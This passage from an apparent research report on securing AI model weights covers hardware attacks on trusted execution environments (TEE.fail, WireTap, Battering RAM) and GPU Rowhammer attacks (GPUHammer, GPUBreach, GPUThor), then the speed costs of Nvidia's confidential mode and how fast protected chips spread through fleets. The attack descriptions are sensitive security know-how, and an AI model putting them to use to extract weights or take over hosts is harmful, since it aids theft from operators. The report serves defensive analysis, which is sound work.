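The attack also affects Nvidia's GPUs, although the researchers didn't break the GPUs' own keys. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* says that attestation reports for Nvidia's H100, H200, B100 and B200 were not tied to a particular virtual machine. An attacker could therefore present a genuine GPU report alongside a false one from the processor and run the work without any TEE protection. The standard proposed by Kostal and colleagues would make this harder by requiring the GPU's report to be tied to the virtual machine, but someone with the processor's key could still lie about the virtual machine.

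Intel's notice on *TEE.fail* (2025) names its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, including Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids, the two Intel families that Nvidia lists for Protected PCIe. Intel says WireTap and Battering RAM, two related attacks published weeks earlier, applied to its third-generation Xeons with older DDR4 memory. Buying a newer Intel server would therefore not have avoided the problem.

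Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. Neither planned to issue a fix, according to SC Media. The weakness comes from the processors' memory encryption method, which is built into the hardware, so a complete repair would probably require new processors.

Operators can still restrict physical access to their servers, but an attacker could buy a server elsewhere, extract its attestation key in private and use the key to impersonate a protected machine. A model owner can reduce this risk by accepting attestation reports only from processors it knows are in a guarded data center. This requires a reliable list of those processors as well as valid signatures.

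TEE.fail followed several years of attacks on the same technology. Unmitigated Risk's timeline includes CacheWarp, which in 2023 was the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering, and HyperTheft, which in 2024 extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. Some flaws like these can be fixed in firmware, but an owner can't know in advance whether the next one can be.

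### Rowhammer and GPU memory

GPU memory has a separate weakness called *Rowhammer*. Memory chips store data as electrical charges packed closely together, and rapidly and repeatedly accessing one row of cells can change bits in a neighbouring row. A program can sometimes exploit this to alter data it has no permission to change. The attacker needs to run code on the GPU but doesn't need to be in the building.

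*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first practical demonstration of a Rowhammer attack on GPUs, and it targeted machine learning models in a workstation card's memory. The researchers found no changed bits on an A100 but couldn't determine why, because the A100 uses a different type of memory and its built-in error correction might have hidden single faults. The H100 and B100 also have built-in error correction.

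Nvidia recommended that owners of vulnerable cards switch on error correction (ECC), which repairs single-bit errors and detects double-bit errors. Owners can turn ECC on or off on the workstation cards, and *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that two cloud companies rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with it off by default. Turning it on can slow the card by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of its memory.

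With ECC off, GPUBreach gave an ordinary program on an A6000 access to all of the GPU's memory, including any model weights there, and potentially control of the whole machine. Other researchers reached similar results that spring. One attack, GeForge, used an RTX 3060, a consumer card, to gain full control of the host, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

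The companies did not treat this as an emergency. Nvidia said it might update its advice, and Google paid the GPUBreach researchers a $600 reward. heise online's *GPUBreach* compares this with the $43,000 Google sometimes pays for serious flaws in Chrome, and infers that Google saw little danger. That was reasonable as long as error correction stopped the attacks.

In August 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that it no longer did. Their attack, *GPUThor* (2026), changed up to 500 times as many bits as one of the earlier attacks and up to 23,500 times as many as GPUHammer. They tested four Ampere workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. In the parts of memory they examined, they found 387 double faults, which ECC can detect but not repair, and two triple faults, which it can miss. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double faults and both triple faults.

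A double fault can stop the GPU's work, which lets an attacker disrupt a service. A triple fault is rarer but more dangerous because the GPU keeps running with altered data. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that researchers used such faults to gain full control of the machine with ECC switched on.

Nvidia had known about the attack since April 29, according to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, and published a security notice with guidance for operators on August 21. OSG (2026), a computing network for researchers, told its members that the attack had no CVE number, the standard identifier for a security flaw, because Rowhammer affects memory chips in general. Operators who rely on CVE numbers to find machines that need attention could therefore miss those vulnerable to the attack.

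No update can replace the memory chips on these cards, but operators can keep ECC on, which still stops the weaker attacks, and avoid giving strangers access to a card that holds valuable weights. *GPUHammer* notes that giving each customer a separate region of the GPU's memory also blocked its attack on other customers' data.

None of these results shows that an A100 or H100 is vulnerable. But the reassuring A100 test dates from 2025, before the stronger attack existed, and GPUHammer warned that built-in error correction can fail if more than two bits change in the same word. In 2025, turning on ECC protected the A6000, a workstation card, against the known attacks, but by August 2026 the card was vulnerable even with ECC on.

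## What it costs to switch protection on

Operators sometimes leave a protection off because it slows their machines, which may be why two cloud companies rented out A6000s without error correction. They face a similar choice with confidential mode on the newer Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, which train and run models normally without it. An operator who turns it on loses some speed and several debugging tools, and may have to upgrade the host server. When the model belongs to a customer, the operator accepts these drawbacks mainly for the customer's benefit.

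The most disputed drawback of switching protection on is lost speed. Measured slowdowns for inference range from almost nothing to 63%, and much of the difference comes from software written for unprotected GPUs.

### Fast arithmetic and slow transfers

Yin and Wang compared the same workloads with confidential mode on and off. They used a server with eight B300s and a cheaper one with two RTX PRO 6000s, and ran a smaller comparison on a Hopper H200.

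Protection hardly slowed the B300's arithmetic. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, ran at 99.8% of normal speed, and a chain of 96,000 multiplications took only 0.12% longer. But when a B300 answered many requests at once, it lost 13 to 27% of its throughput, the number of tokens it produces per second. In a test with a low, fixed rate of requests, the loss was only 1.1%, because the GPU had spare time to make up for the delays.

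Yin and Wang ran most of the main tests only once, so small differences could be noise, but they base their conclusions on large effects, the smallest being a 13% loss. Their company, Phala, benefits if customers consider confidential computing practical.

The losses come from traffic between the host and the GPU. A language model produces its answers one token at a time. In each round, the serving program on the host prepares the inputs, the GPU computes the next token for every request, and the program reads the results. Confidential mode slows this down in four steps:

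1. **Small copies.** Before each round, the program sends the GPU small tables of bookkeeping data. vLLM, the open-source serving program that Yin and Wang tested, made six such copies per round.
2. **A fixed delay.** Each copy has to go through the encrypted bounce buffer. Yin and Wang estimate that preparing the buffer takes about 330 microseconds, even if the copy contains only a few bytes.
3. **Waiting.** A program can normally request a copy and carry on with other work. In confidential mode, it has to wait for the copy to finish, even if it asked not to.
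4. **Queueing.** A GPU can normally handle several copies at once. In confidential mode, all copies within one context (a program's session on the GPU) go through one after another. Spreading them over 16 parallel streams brought almost no gain.

Meanwhile, the GPU sits idle. In the test that Yin and Wang examined most closely, confidential mode raised the average time for each of 1,138 small copies from 32 to 1,389 microseconds. This slowdown accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds that the mode added.

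Large transfers slow down too. One context could send data to the B300 at 11 gigabytes per second, down from 55. Faster encryption would not help much, because disabling the processor's widest encryption instructions reduced transfer speed by only 3.4%. Running several programs at once, each with its own context, raised the speed to 34 gigabytes per second.

### Recovering the speed with software

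vLLM normally saves time by reading the results of one round while it prepares the next. Without confidential mode, this overlap saves about 3 milliseconds per round. With confidential mode, the copies have to queue anyway, and attempting the overlap costs about 4 milliseconds.

Turning the overlap off, which takes one setting, raised a protected B300's throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. An unprotected B300 reached 4,522 with the overlap on, so the change recovered 57% of the loss. With the overlap off, the unprotected B300 reached 4,153, so giving up the overlap accounts for about 88% of the remaining loss.

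Yin and Wang also wrote a patch of about 30 lines that moves the waiting to a separate thread, so the main program can continue. At 512 simultaneous requests, the patch raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 without protection, which recovers about half of the loss. Yin and Wang say it recovers up to 92% of the loss, but in their measurements 92% is the patched throughput as a share of the unprotected throughput.

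Model loading times improved far more. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took 287 seconds to load in confidential mode with vLLM's default loader. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by opening eight contexts in advance and sending different parts of the model through them in parallel. Some of that gain was already available from an existing fast loader, which took 36 seconds. Loading time matters whenever an operator switches models or restarts a failed server, because the GPU can't answer requests until the weights are loaded.

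### Why faster chips lose more

With protection on and similar software, the RTX PRO 6000 lost about 10% of its throughput and the much faster B300 lost about 26%. A faster GPU finishes its own work sooner, but the delays between host and GPU stay about the same. For example, a 5-millisecond delay takes up 10% of a 50-millisecond round but 25% of a 20-millisecond round.

The H200 had the same kind of delays and fits the same explanation. With default settings, it lost 11% on a model on which the B300 lost 21%. The comparison isn't exact, because the B300 needed a newer version of vLLM.

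If this continues, each new generation will lose more speed to unsuitable software even as its security circuits improve. An operator that replaces Hopper servers with Blackwell ones can't assume that its old settings will still be good enough. Direct memory access through TDISP should reduce the delays once mainstream software supports it.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai, reports a wide range of throughput losses on a single server. With unmodified software, a B200 running a small model lost 34 to 39%. With patched software, a B200 running a larger model lost a median of 1.2% and at most 6.5% across tests with different prompt and answer lengths.

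Asad and Grunseid trace part of the slowdown to the commands that start each piece of work on the GPU. Confidential mode encrypts these commands and adds about 12 microseconds to each, and a program can send more than 180 per round. Their main remedy is CUDA graphs, a feature that records a series of GPU operations and starts them all with one command. In a synthetic test, confidential mode made each round take 2.41 times as long without CUDA graphs and 1.04 times as long with them.

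Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested one H100 on Google Cloud. Protection reduced throughput by 15.0% for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 17.5% for one with 30 billion. The paper reports larger figures, 17.7% and 21.1%, because it divides the difference by the protected GPU's throughput instead of normal throughput. They did not measure where the extra time was spent, so it is unclear how much of the loss better software could recover.

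Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance with confidential mode on in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. It tested a 397-billion-parameter model on B300s, using software patched for confidential mode. Performance fell by 1.0 to 7.5% across 14 combinations of load and prompt length. Only two combinations reached 98% of normal performance, and the average was about 96%.

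Two more studies widen the range of reported losses. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) found losses of 35 to 63% on an H200, while *Confidential LLM Inference* reports 4 to 8% on H100s.

| Source | GPU | Model and software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Models with 26 to 35 billion parameters, default vLLM | 13 to 27% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | 8 billion parameters, unmodified software | 34 to 39% |
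| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | 72 billion parameters, patched software | 1.2% median, 6.5% worst |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | 229 billion parameters, patched software, long answers | About 3% |
| Nvidia | B300s | 397 billion parameters, patched software | 1.0 to 7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 7 and 30 billion parameters | 15.0 and 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | 8 billion parameters | 35 to 63% |
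| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100 | Llama 2 models | 4 to 8% |

Patched software explains most of the low figures. The amount of work in each round also matters, because the fixed delays take up a smaller share of the time when the GPU has more to compute. Schambach and colleagues, who used a small model on a fast GPU, found a loss of 63% with one request at a time and 35% with 64 at a time.

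When several GPUs share a model, the loss also depends on the length of the answers. In one series of tests on eight B200s, it fell from 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens to about 1% for answers of 2,048. The GPUs exchange the most encrypted data over NVLink while they process the prompt, and a longer answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. Asad and Grunseid also ran the model on four GPUs instead of eight, which halved the loss to 1.5% and still delivered 94% of the throughput.

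The lowest Blackwell figures come from Nvidia and a confidential computing company, so independent tests of patched software would be valuable. For now, an operator might plan to lose 1 to 8% of performance on Blackwell with well-tuned software, and 13 to 40% with the default software. An operator who tries only the defaults could easily conclude that confidential mode slows the machines too much. For similar H100 machines, Wang and colleagues recommend starting with 15 to 25% spare capacity.

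### Training on one server and on many

Confidential mode slows training more than well-tuned inference because GPUs constantly exchange weight updates during training. On eight B200s in one server, Asad and Grunseid found that each training step took 11 to 13% longer in confidential mode with 16-bit numbers and 24% longer with 8-bit numbers. They attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs and consider it a limit of the hardware.

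Developers train their largest models across many servers, but there appear to be no public measurements of confidential training done this way. Asad and Grunseid left it out of their tests. The available clues suggest it would be slow. *Confidential LLM Inference* cites a limit of 3 gigabytes per second between confidential virtual machines with one H100 each, compared with 40 without protection. Without GPUDirect RDMA, all the data has to pass through the main processors.

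Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* why frequent exchanges add so much overhead. GPUs commonly combine their updates by passing pieces of them around a ring. Each GPU must encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives, and a larger ring takes more steps. They count 4 × (*n* − 1) encryption and authentication operations per exchange for *n* GPUs, or 12 with four GPUs and 28 with eight. The largest model they tested needed 142 exchanges in every training step.

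In Lee and colleagues' experiment with four GPUs, training took 8.7 times as long on average and almost 42 times as long for the largest model. Sending the updates in fewer, larger batches reduced the largest model's slowdown to about three times. But they had to imitate Nvidia's encryption with their own software, because Nvidia had not released a suitable driver. In the tests on eight B200s, Blackwell's dedicated NVLink circuits did much better. The slowdowns in the four-GPU experiment may be a better guide to traffic between servers, where the main processors have to handle the encryption.

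### What a loss means for a large fleet

If an operator with 100,000 GPUs loses 13% of their throughput, it loses the output of 13,000 GPUs. It would need about 15,000 more to replace that output, because the added GPUs would also run in confidential mode and lose 13%. At $2.10 an hour, the price of renting an H100 in December 2025, 13,000 GPUs rented around the clock would earn about $240 million a year. A 3% loss would equal the output of 3,000 GPUs, or about $55 million a year. The operator loses this revenue only if customers would have rented the lost capacity.

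The loss also matters when electricity is scarce. Asad and Grunseid point out that confidential mode doesn't increase a GPU's power draw and often lowers it, because the GPU spends more time waiting. But in their worst test with unmodified software, a B200 drew 21% less power and produced 39% fewer tokens, so it used about 29% more electricity per token. A data center already at its power limit would have difficulty making up for such a loss with more GPUs.

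### Interruptions, lost tools and upgrades

Turning on confidential mode takes each server out of service for a restart and can lead to later interruptions. According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025), the driver normally shuts down when nobody is using the GPU, which destroys the session keys. The GPU then has to reset and wipe its memory before it can start a new session. A background program prevents the shutdown, but the operator has to keep it running.

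Engineers also lose some of the tools they use to find out why a model is slow. Confidential mode blocks Nvidia's Nsight tools from examining the GPU's work and makes some GPU timers inaccurate. Asad and Grunseid found that these timers could report negative durations. Some AI software uses the timers to choose the fastest version of each operation, so without a patch it may choose a slow one. Developer mode can help engineers with these problems, but only on test servers.

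Two features for sharing a GPU, Multi-Instance GPU and Multi-Process Service, also don't work when protection is on. An operator that normally runs several small models on one GPU may therefore need more GPUs, on top of any loss of speed.

Even a host server with a suitable processor may need more memory. Nvidia advises having twice as much memory as the virtual machines can use, because of a flaw in older versions of QEMU, the program that runs them. Nvidia also requires a licence for production use, according to its *Licensing* page.

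Operators also have fewer software choices. Nvidia tested the early-access version of its confidential containers only on Hopper GPUs with AMD host processors and one driver release, according to its *Platform Support* page. Version 1.1.0 added the B300 and another host operating system, according to Nvidia's *Release Notes*. An operator whose fleet runs something else has to change its standard software or do its own testing.

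All this requires people who understand firmware, virtual machines, attestation and AI serving. Such people are probably scarce, and even specialists can get misleading results. Asad and Grunseid at first measured a 16% loss on a workload whose true loss was 2%, because an earlier test had left the GPU in a faulty state. An operator that made the same mistake might reject confidential mode because of it.

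### What clouds offer and developers use

Customers can avoid some of this work by renting a confidential machine, but public H100 options are limited. Microsoft Azure has offered confidential virtual machines with one H100 since September 2024. Wang and colleagues note that Google Cloud also provides confidential H100s only on a machine type with a single GPU. A machine with one H100 can't hold the largest models.

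Google Cloud also supports the RTX PRO 6000 and the GB300, while Amazon relies on attestation through Nitro. Other cloud companies, including CoreWeave, are adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, but customers may not be able to rent it on every chip yet.

There is less public evidence about what AI developers use themselves. *OTRO* (2026), a research paper on confidential inference, reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google are building production services on protected processors and GPUs. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute also run on protected accelerators, but the protection is mainly for users' data rather than model weights.

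The white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes how a developer could protect its weights during inference, but a published design is not evidence that Anthropic runs Claude this way. None of these sources gives the share of a developer's accelerators that run in confidential mode. Developers may prefer to keep this from potential thieves, so their silence doesn't prove that they leave confidential mode off.

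## How fast a new protection spreads through a fleet

A new hardware protection goes through four stages before it covers most of a fleet: engineers design it, the chipmaker increases production of chips that contain it, those chips replace older ones, and operators switch it on. The stages overlap because an operator can protect its newest servers years before it retires the last old ones. Chip sales give a rough count of the accelerators that can run in confidential mode, but not of those that have it switched on.

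### Design and production

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding new circuits to all the leading accelerator designs might take one to four years. Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules, but they mention reports that a major change to a chip's architecture takes about three years from design to rollout.

More than a year can pass between engineers finishing a chip's design and customers using it. In August 2025, Nvidia said on its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the Rubin chips were already at the factory. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July 2026, and CoreWeave's customers got their first Rubin racks in October. An engineer who thought of a new security circuit in the autumn of 2025 was therefore too late to add it to Rubin, even though customers couldn't use the chip for another year.

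Missing the deadline for a chip generation delays a new protection less than it used to. Nvidia once released a new generation every two or three years and now does so about once a year, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the US think tank IFP.

Nvidia takes most of a year to switch its production to a new chip generation after sales begin. Epoch AI estimates quarterly chip sales from Nvidia's revenue and reported prices. By these estimates, Hopper chips made up about 42% of the computing power Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2022, 87% two quarters later and 98% at the end of 2023. Blackwell's share rose at almost the same rate, from 41% in the last quarter of 2024 to 95% in the third quarter of 2025.

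The chips then need to be installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that CoreWeave took about three months to put new hardware into service in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. Chipmakers may also record a sale before the cloud company receives the chip. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each matching the rated performance of one H100. About 20 million had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, but only 16 million would have been running if the average delay between sale and use was one quarter, or 12 million if it was two.

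### The turnover formula

Suppose that from a certain date every new accelerator has the protection. Let *g* be the factor by which yearly additions of computing power grow, *L* the number of years that each chip serves, and *t* the number of years since that date. If the latest year's additions are 1, those of the year before were 1/*g*, those of the year before that 1/*g*², and so on. The fleet consists of the last *L* years of additions, and its protected part consists of the last *t* years. Adding up each series and dividing the protected part by the whole gives the protected share:

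S(t) = (1 − g^−t) / (1 − g^−L), for t up to L

After *L* years the operator has retired the last old chip, and the share is 100%. If purchases don't grow, the share is *t*/*L*, because the operator replaces an equal part of the fleet each year.

The formula needs a growth rate. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or doubled about every nine months. In 2023, it had grown at roughly six times a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

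With *g* = 2.5 and a service life of five years, the protected share after two years is (1 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.01), or 85%. The table compares this with slower growth. If sales doubled every 18 months instead of every nine, they would grow by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

| Yearly growth in additions | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 61% | 85% | 95% | 98% |
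| 1.6 times | 41% | 67% | 84% | 94% |
| None | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

Growth in purchases affects these results far more than service life does. When purchases grow 2.5-fold a year, the first-year share is 64% if chips last three years and 60% if they last eight, so it makes almost no difference to the protected share whether an accelerator's economic life is closer to three years or six, which is disputed. Without growth, the first-year share would be 33% with a three-year life and 13% with an eight-year one.

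The right growth rate also depends on whether one counts chips or computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 2.8 times as much computing power in the year to September 2025 as in the year before, but only about 1.4 times as many chips, because each Blackwell GPU has roughly two and a half times the computing power of an H100. The row for 1.6 times, or an even slower rate, therefore gives a better estimate of the share of a fleet's chips that have a protection.

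A capable chip is protected only once its operator switches the protection on. If operators do so on half of the capable chips, which make up 85% of the fleet after two years, 42% of the fleet is protected.

Late hardware holds back a new protection for longer than late software does. If the driver for the protection arrives a year after the chips, nobody can use the protection in that year. Once the driver arrives and the operator has restarted its servers, the protection works on every suitable chip already in service. At current growth, those chips would provide 61% of the fleet's computing power. If the circuits themselves arrive a year late, the chips sold in that year will lack them for their whole service life.

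### How well the formula fits past generations

Epoch AI has also estimated each generation's share of Nvidia's installed computing power up to the end of 2024. Hopper accounted for 3% in early 2023, 49% a year later and 77% in the last quarter of 2024. With *g* = 2.5, the formula gives 61% after one year and 81% after a year and three quarters. Ampere similarly rose from 4% in the second quarter of 2020 to 49% after one year and 79% after two, compared with 61% and 85% from the formula.

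The production ramp explains most of the gap. The formula assumes that every new chip has the feature from the first day and that sales keep growing at their usual pace, but Nvidia was making very few Hopper chips at the start of 2023 and was still selling A100s. Half of the Hopper computing power added between early 2023 and early 2024 came in the last quarter of that period. For both generations, the ramp delayed the curve by about two to four months.

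Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips in the last quarter of 2024. By the end of September 2025, they made up 54% of the computing power that Nvidia had sold since the start of 2022. All the chips sold in that last year together made up 68%. Blackwell's share was smaller because customers were still buying Hopper chips, so Blackwell made up only 79% of the computing power sold that year.

The accuracy of these checks depends on the sales estimates, and the estimates for Hopper disagree. In Epoch AI's newer data, Hopper made up 77% of the computing power sold from the start of 2022 to the end of 2023. In the older data, it reached that share a year later. The newer data leave out chips sold before 2022, but that explains only part of the difference, so Hopper may well have taken over faster than the older data suggest.

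### Shares by generation in 2026

The table gives each generation's share of the computing power that Nvidia has sold since 2022. The figures for 2024 and October 2025 are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. The row for the end of 2025 also uses Epoch AI's estimate in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by then. The last row is a projection that assumes Nvidia's sales grew 2.5 times in 2026, with a small allowance for further Hopper sales.

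| Date | Ampere | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 7% | 82% | 11% | 0% |
| October 2025 | 3% | 41% | 56% | 0% |
| End of 2025 | about 2% | about 36% | about 61% | 0% |
| End of 2026 (projection) | about 1% | about 15% | about 84% with Rubin | included under Blackwell |

IFP independently expected Hopper to make up slightly over a third of the combined computing power of Hopper and Blackwell by the end of 2025, which agrees with the table. The Blackwell share for October 2025 may be a little low. Nvidia's chief executive said that the company had sold 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by then, while Epoch AI's model gives about 2.5 million. Using 3 million would raise the share to about 60%.

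Rubin's share at the end of 2026 is hard to estimate but probably small. I-Connect007's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* reports a forecast that Rubin would make up 22% of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments in 2026, down from an earlier 29%. Since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July, nearly all of those shipments would have to come in the last five months of the year.

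Shares by number of chips are quite different. By October 2025, Blackwell made up only 27% of the data center GPUs that Nvidia had sold since 2022, while Hopper made up 62% and Ampere 11%. About a quarter of those Hoppers were H20s, a much weaker version for China.

Nvidia introduced the circuits for confidential mode with its Hopper chips and kept them in the next generation, Blackwell. Chips with these circuits provided roughly 97% of the computing power sold between 2022 and October 2025, though some of them are in servers whose main processors can't support the mode. Fast encryption of NVLink began with Blackwell, so it could cover at most 56% of that computing power.

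Even that overstates what operators could use at the time. Epoch AI believes Nvidia sells most Blackwell GPUs in racks of 72, and Nvidia didn't announce until October 2026 that it was extending confidential computing to those racks.

Google's fleet turned over even faster. Trillium, the first TPU generation to which Google extended its security architecture, became available to Google's data centers in the third quarter of 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. By early November 2025, Trillium and its successor Ironwood made up about 74% of the TPU computing power delivered since late 2022. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter.

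### From the first design to a protected frontier

Petrie and Aarne propose flexHEG, hardware for proving how a developer uses its accelerators. They estimate that designing it would take one to four years, and that the previous generation of accelerators would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier development. In total, accelerators with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the others at the frontier.

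The timeline starts when the chipmaker begins active work, not when someone proposes the protection or a government asks for it. A chipmaker that started at the end of 2026 would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

According to the turnover formula, the protected share at current growth would be 93% after 2.7 years and 98% after 3.9. The displacement estimate therefore describes the time until nearly all computing power is on protected chips, and an operator could have most of it on them much sooner. If computing power grew 1.6 times a year instead, the shares would be only 79% and 93%. Petrie and Aarne also expect displacement to take longer if growth slows, and they doubt that computing power can continue to grow exponentially after 2030, because it would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

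Their estimate applies to a new design. A chipmaker could be faster if it already has suitable circuits in another product or only needs to change the code in a programmable security processor. But the estimate doesn't include the time operators take to switch the feature on. If confidential mode is a guide, the software might become usable in stages over a further year or two, although much of that could happen while old chips are still being replaced.

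### Do old chips still matter?

These figures can support opposite conclusions about how urgent new protections are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that even if chips lasted forever, the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all AI computing power. This might suggest that it's fine to wait for a better design, because growth will soon make today's chips a negligible part of the total.

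Petrie and Aarne see more urgency in the same growth. They wanted flexHEG hardware to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, because companies plan to build enormous data centers between 2025 and 2030 and may still be developing AI on that hardware afterwards. Each year of delay adds more chips without the feature than the year before.

Both arguments are correct, because one is about the protected share of the fleet and the other is about how much of the original unprotected computing power is still running. The next table compares the two, assuming growth of 2.5 times a year and a five-year service life.

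| Years after all new chips have the protection | Protected share of the fleet | Original unprotected computing power still in service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 98% |
| 2 | 85% | 95% |
| 3 | 95% | 85% |
| 4 | 98% | 61% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% |

Three years after the new protection arrives, unprotected chips provide only 5% of the fleet's computing power, yet 85% of the original unprotected capacity is still in service. A fast-growing fleet is young, so most of its chips have most of their service lives ahead of them when the protection arrives, and buying many more chips afterward doesn't retire the old ones any sooner.

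Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China by October 2025, according to its chief executive. They provided about 20% of the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of that year. If the computing power added each year grows 2.5-fold annually, that share falls to about 8% at the end of 2026 and 3% at the end of 2027. But with a service life of five years, nearly all 4 million GPUs would still be running at the end of 2027, and more than 3 million at the end of 2028, all without Blackwell's fast NVLink encryption.

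Customers also kept buying Hopper chips after Nvidia began selling Blackwell, which was better. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 700,000 H100s and H200s in the first ten months of 2025, when Blackwell was already on the market.

The share is the better measure for a developer that wants to know whether it has enough protected chips for its most valuable models, since four million old GPUs don't put a model at risk if it never runs on them. The number of old chips matters more if the developer can't control where copies of the weights go, because even 3% of the world's computing power is more than enough to hold a copy of every frontier model.

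If the new circuits arrive a year late, 2.5 times as much unprotected computing power is in service at their launch as if they had arrived on time. Three years after the original date, 15% of the fleet's computing power is unprotected instead of 5%.

The case for waiting depends heavily on continued growth. Suppose that sales grow 2.5-fold each year until the new protection arrives and then stay level. The protected share would be 38% after one year, 56% after two and 68% after three, compared with 61%, 85% and 95% if growth continued. The chips bought just before the slowdown would remain a large part of the fleet until they were retired. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026 and saw no guarantee that rapid growth would continue. A buyer who expects a slowdown therefore has more reason to get new protections into the chips it is buying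 now.

### The developers' own fleets

World totals include many chips that never hold valuable weights. Some run systems that recommend videos or advertisements, and others run models whose weights anyone can download. The fleets that matter most for theft belong to the few companies with the most capable unreleased models.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together they had about 6.1 million, less than 40% of the 16 million probably running worldwide. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because their parent companies use the same chips for other purposes.

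OpenAI's fleet has grown faster than the world's, at about four times a year in both 2024 and 2025. If it kept growing at that rate and every added chip had a new protection, the protection would cover 75% of the fleet's computing power after one year and 94% after two. Epoch AI's model implies that Blackwell made up roughly 63% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, but only 40% of its GPUs. That 63% would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, almost three times as much as OpenAI's whole fleet a year earlier. OpenAI hasn't published its mix of chips. Epoch AI inferred it from Nvidia's overall sales, so OpenAI's real fleet could be older or newer.

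OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power under long-term contracts, and Epoch AI infers that the chips stay in OpenAI's fleet for several years. When a developer rents GPUs, the cloud company decides when to replace them, and the developer may have agreed to pay for them until the contract ends. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so a few owners increasingly decide how fast old chips leave service.

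A fast-growing developer doesn't always add new chips, and may accept older ones when chips are scarce. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had built for itself. IFP reports that in June 2025 the Colossus fleet consisted of 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer GB200s. If Anthropic got a similar mix, more than 70% of the computing power it gained came from Hopper chips (the H100s and H200s), over a year after Blackwell went on sale. The turnover formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that every chip a developer adds is new.

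The largest training clusters also tend to use older chips than the average fleet. In December 2025, Blackwell was overtaking Hopper in total computing power, but 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters, including the top seven, still used mainly Hopper chips. IFP knew of no published model trained on Blackwell. The newest clusters may have been missing from public records, but for at least a year after Blackwell went on sale, its share of worldwide sales was a poor guide to which chips held the weights of the largest models during training.

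## What a fleet of old and new chips can prove

Anyone who wants to know whether a developer's weights are safe needs *assurance*, which means a specific claim about a system and evidence for believing it. Sales figures aren't enough because they don't show which machines hold the weights. An auditor can test the claim "only attested chips can decrypt these weights", but "our fleet is secure" is too vague.

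To support that claim, the operator has to show that every stored copy is encrypted, that the key service gives the key only to machines that pass attestation, and that the attestation check rejects the machines it should. Logs from the key service can show which machines received the key, but they don't record any copy an engineer made before the weights were encrypted.

A passed attestation can also be misleading. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security company's audit of a service that runs on AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs. The auditors found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. In one, the system loaded configuration files after taking its measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used such a file to load harmful code, and the server would still have passed attestation. Meta fixed this before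 launch.

### Why the protected share says little about theft

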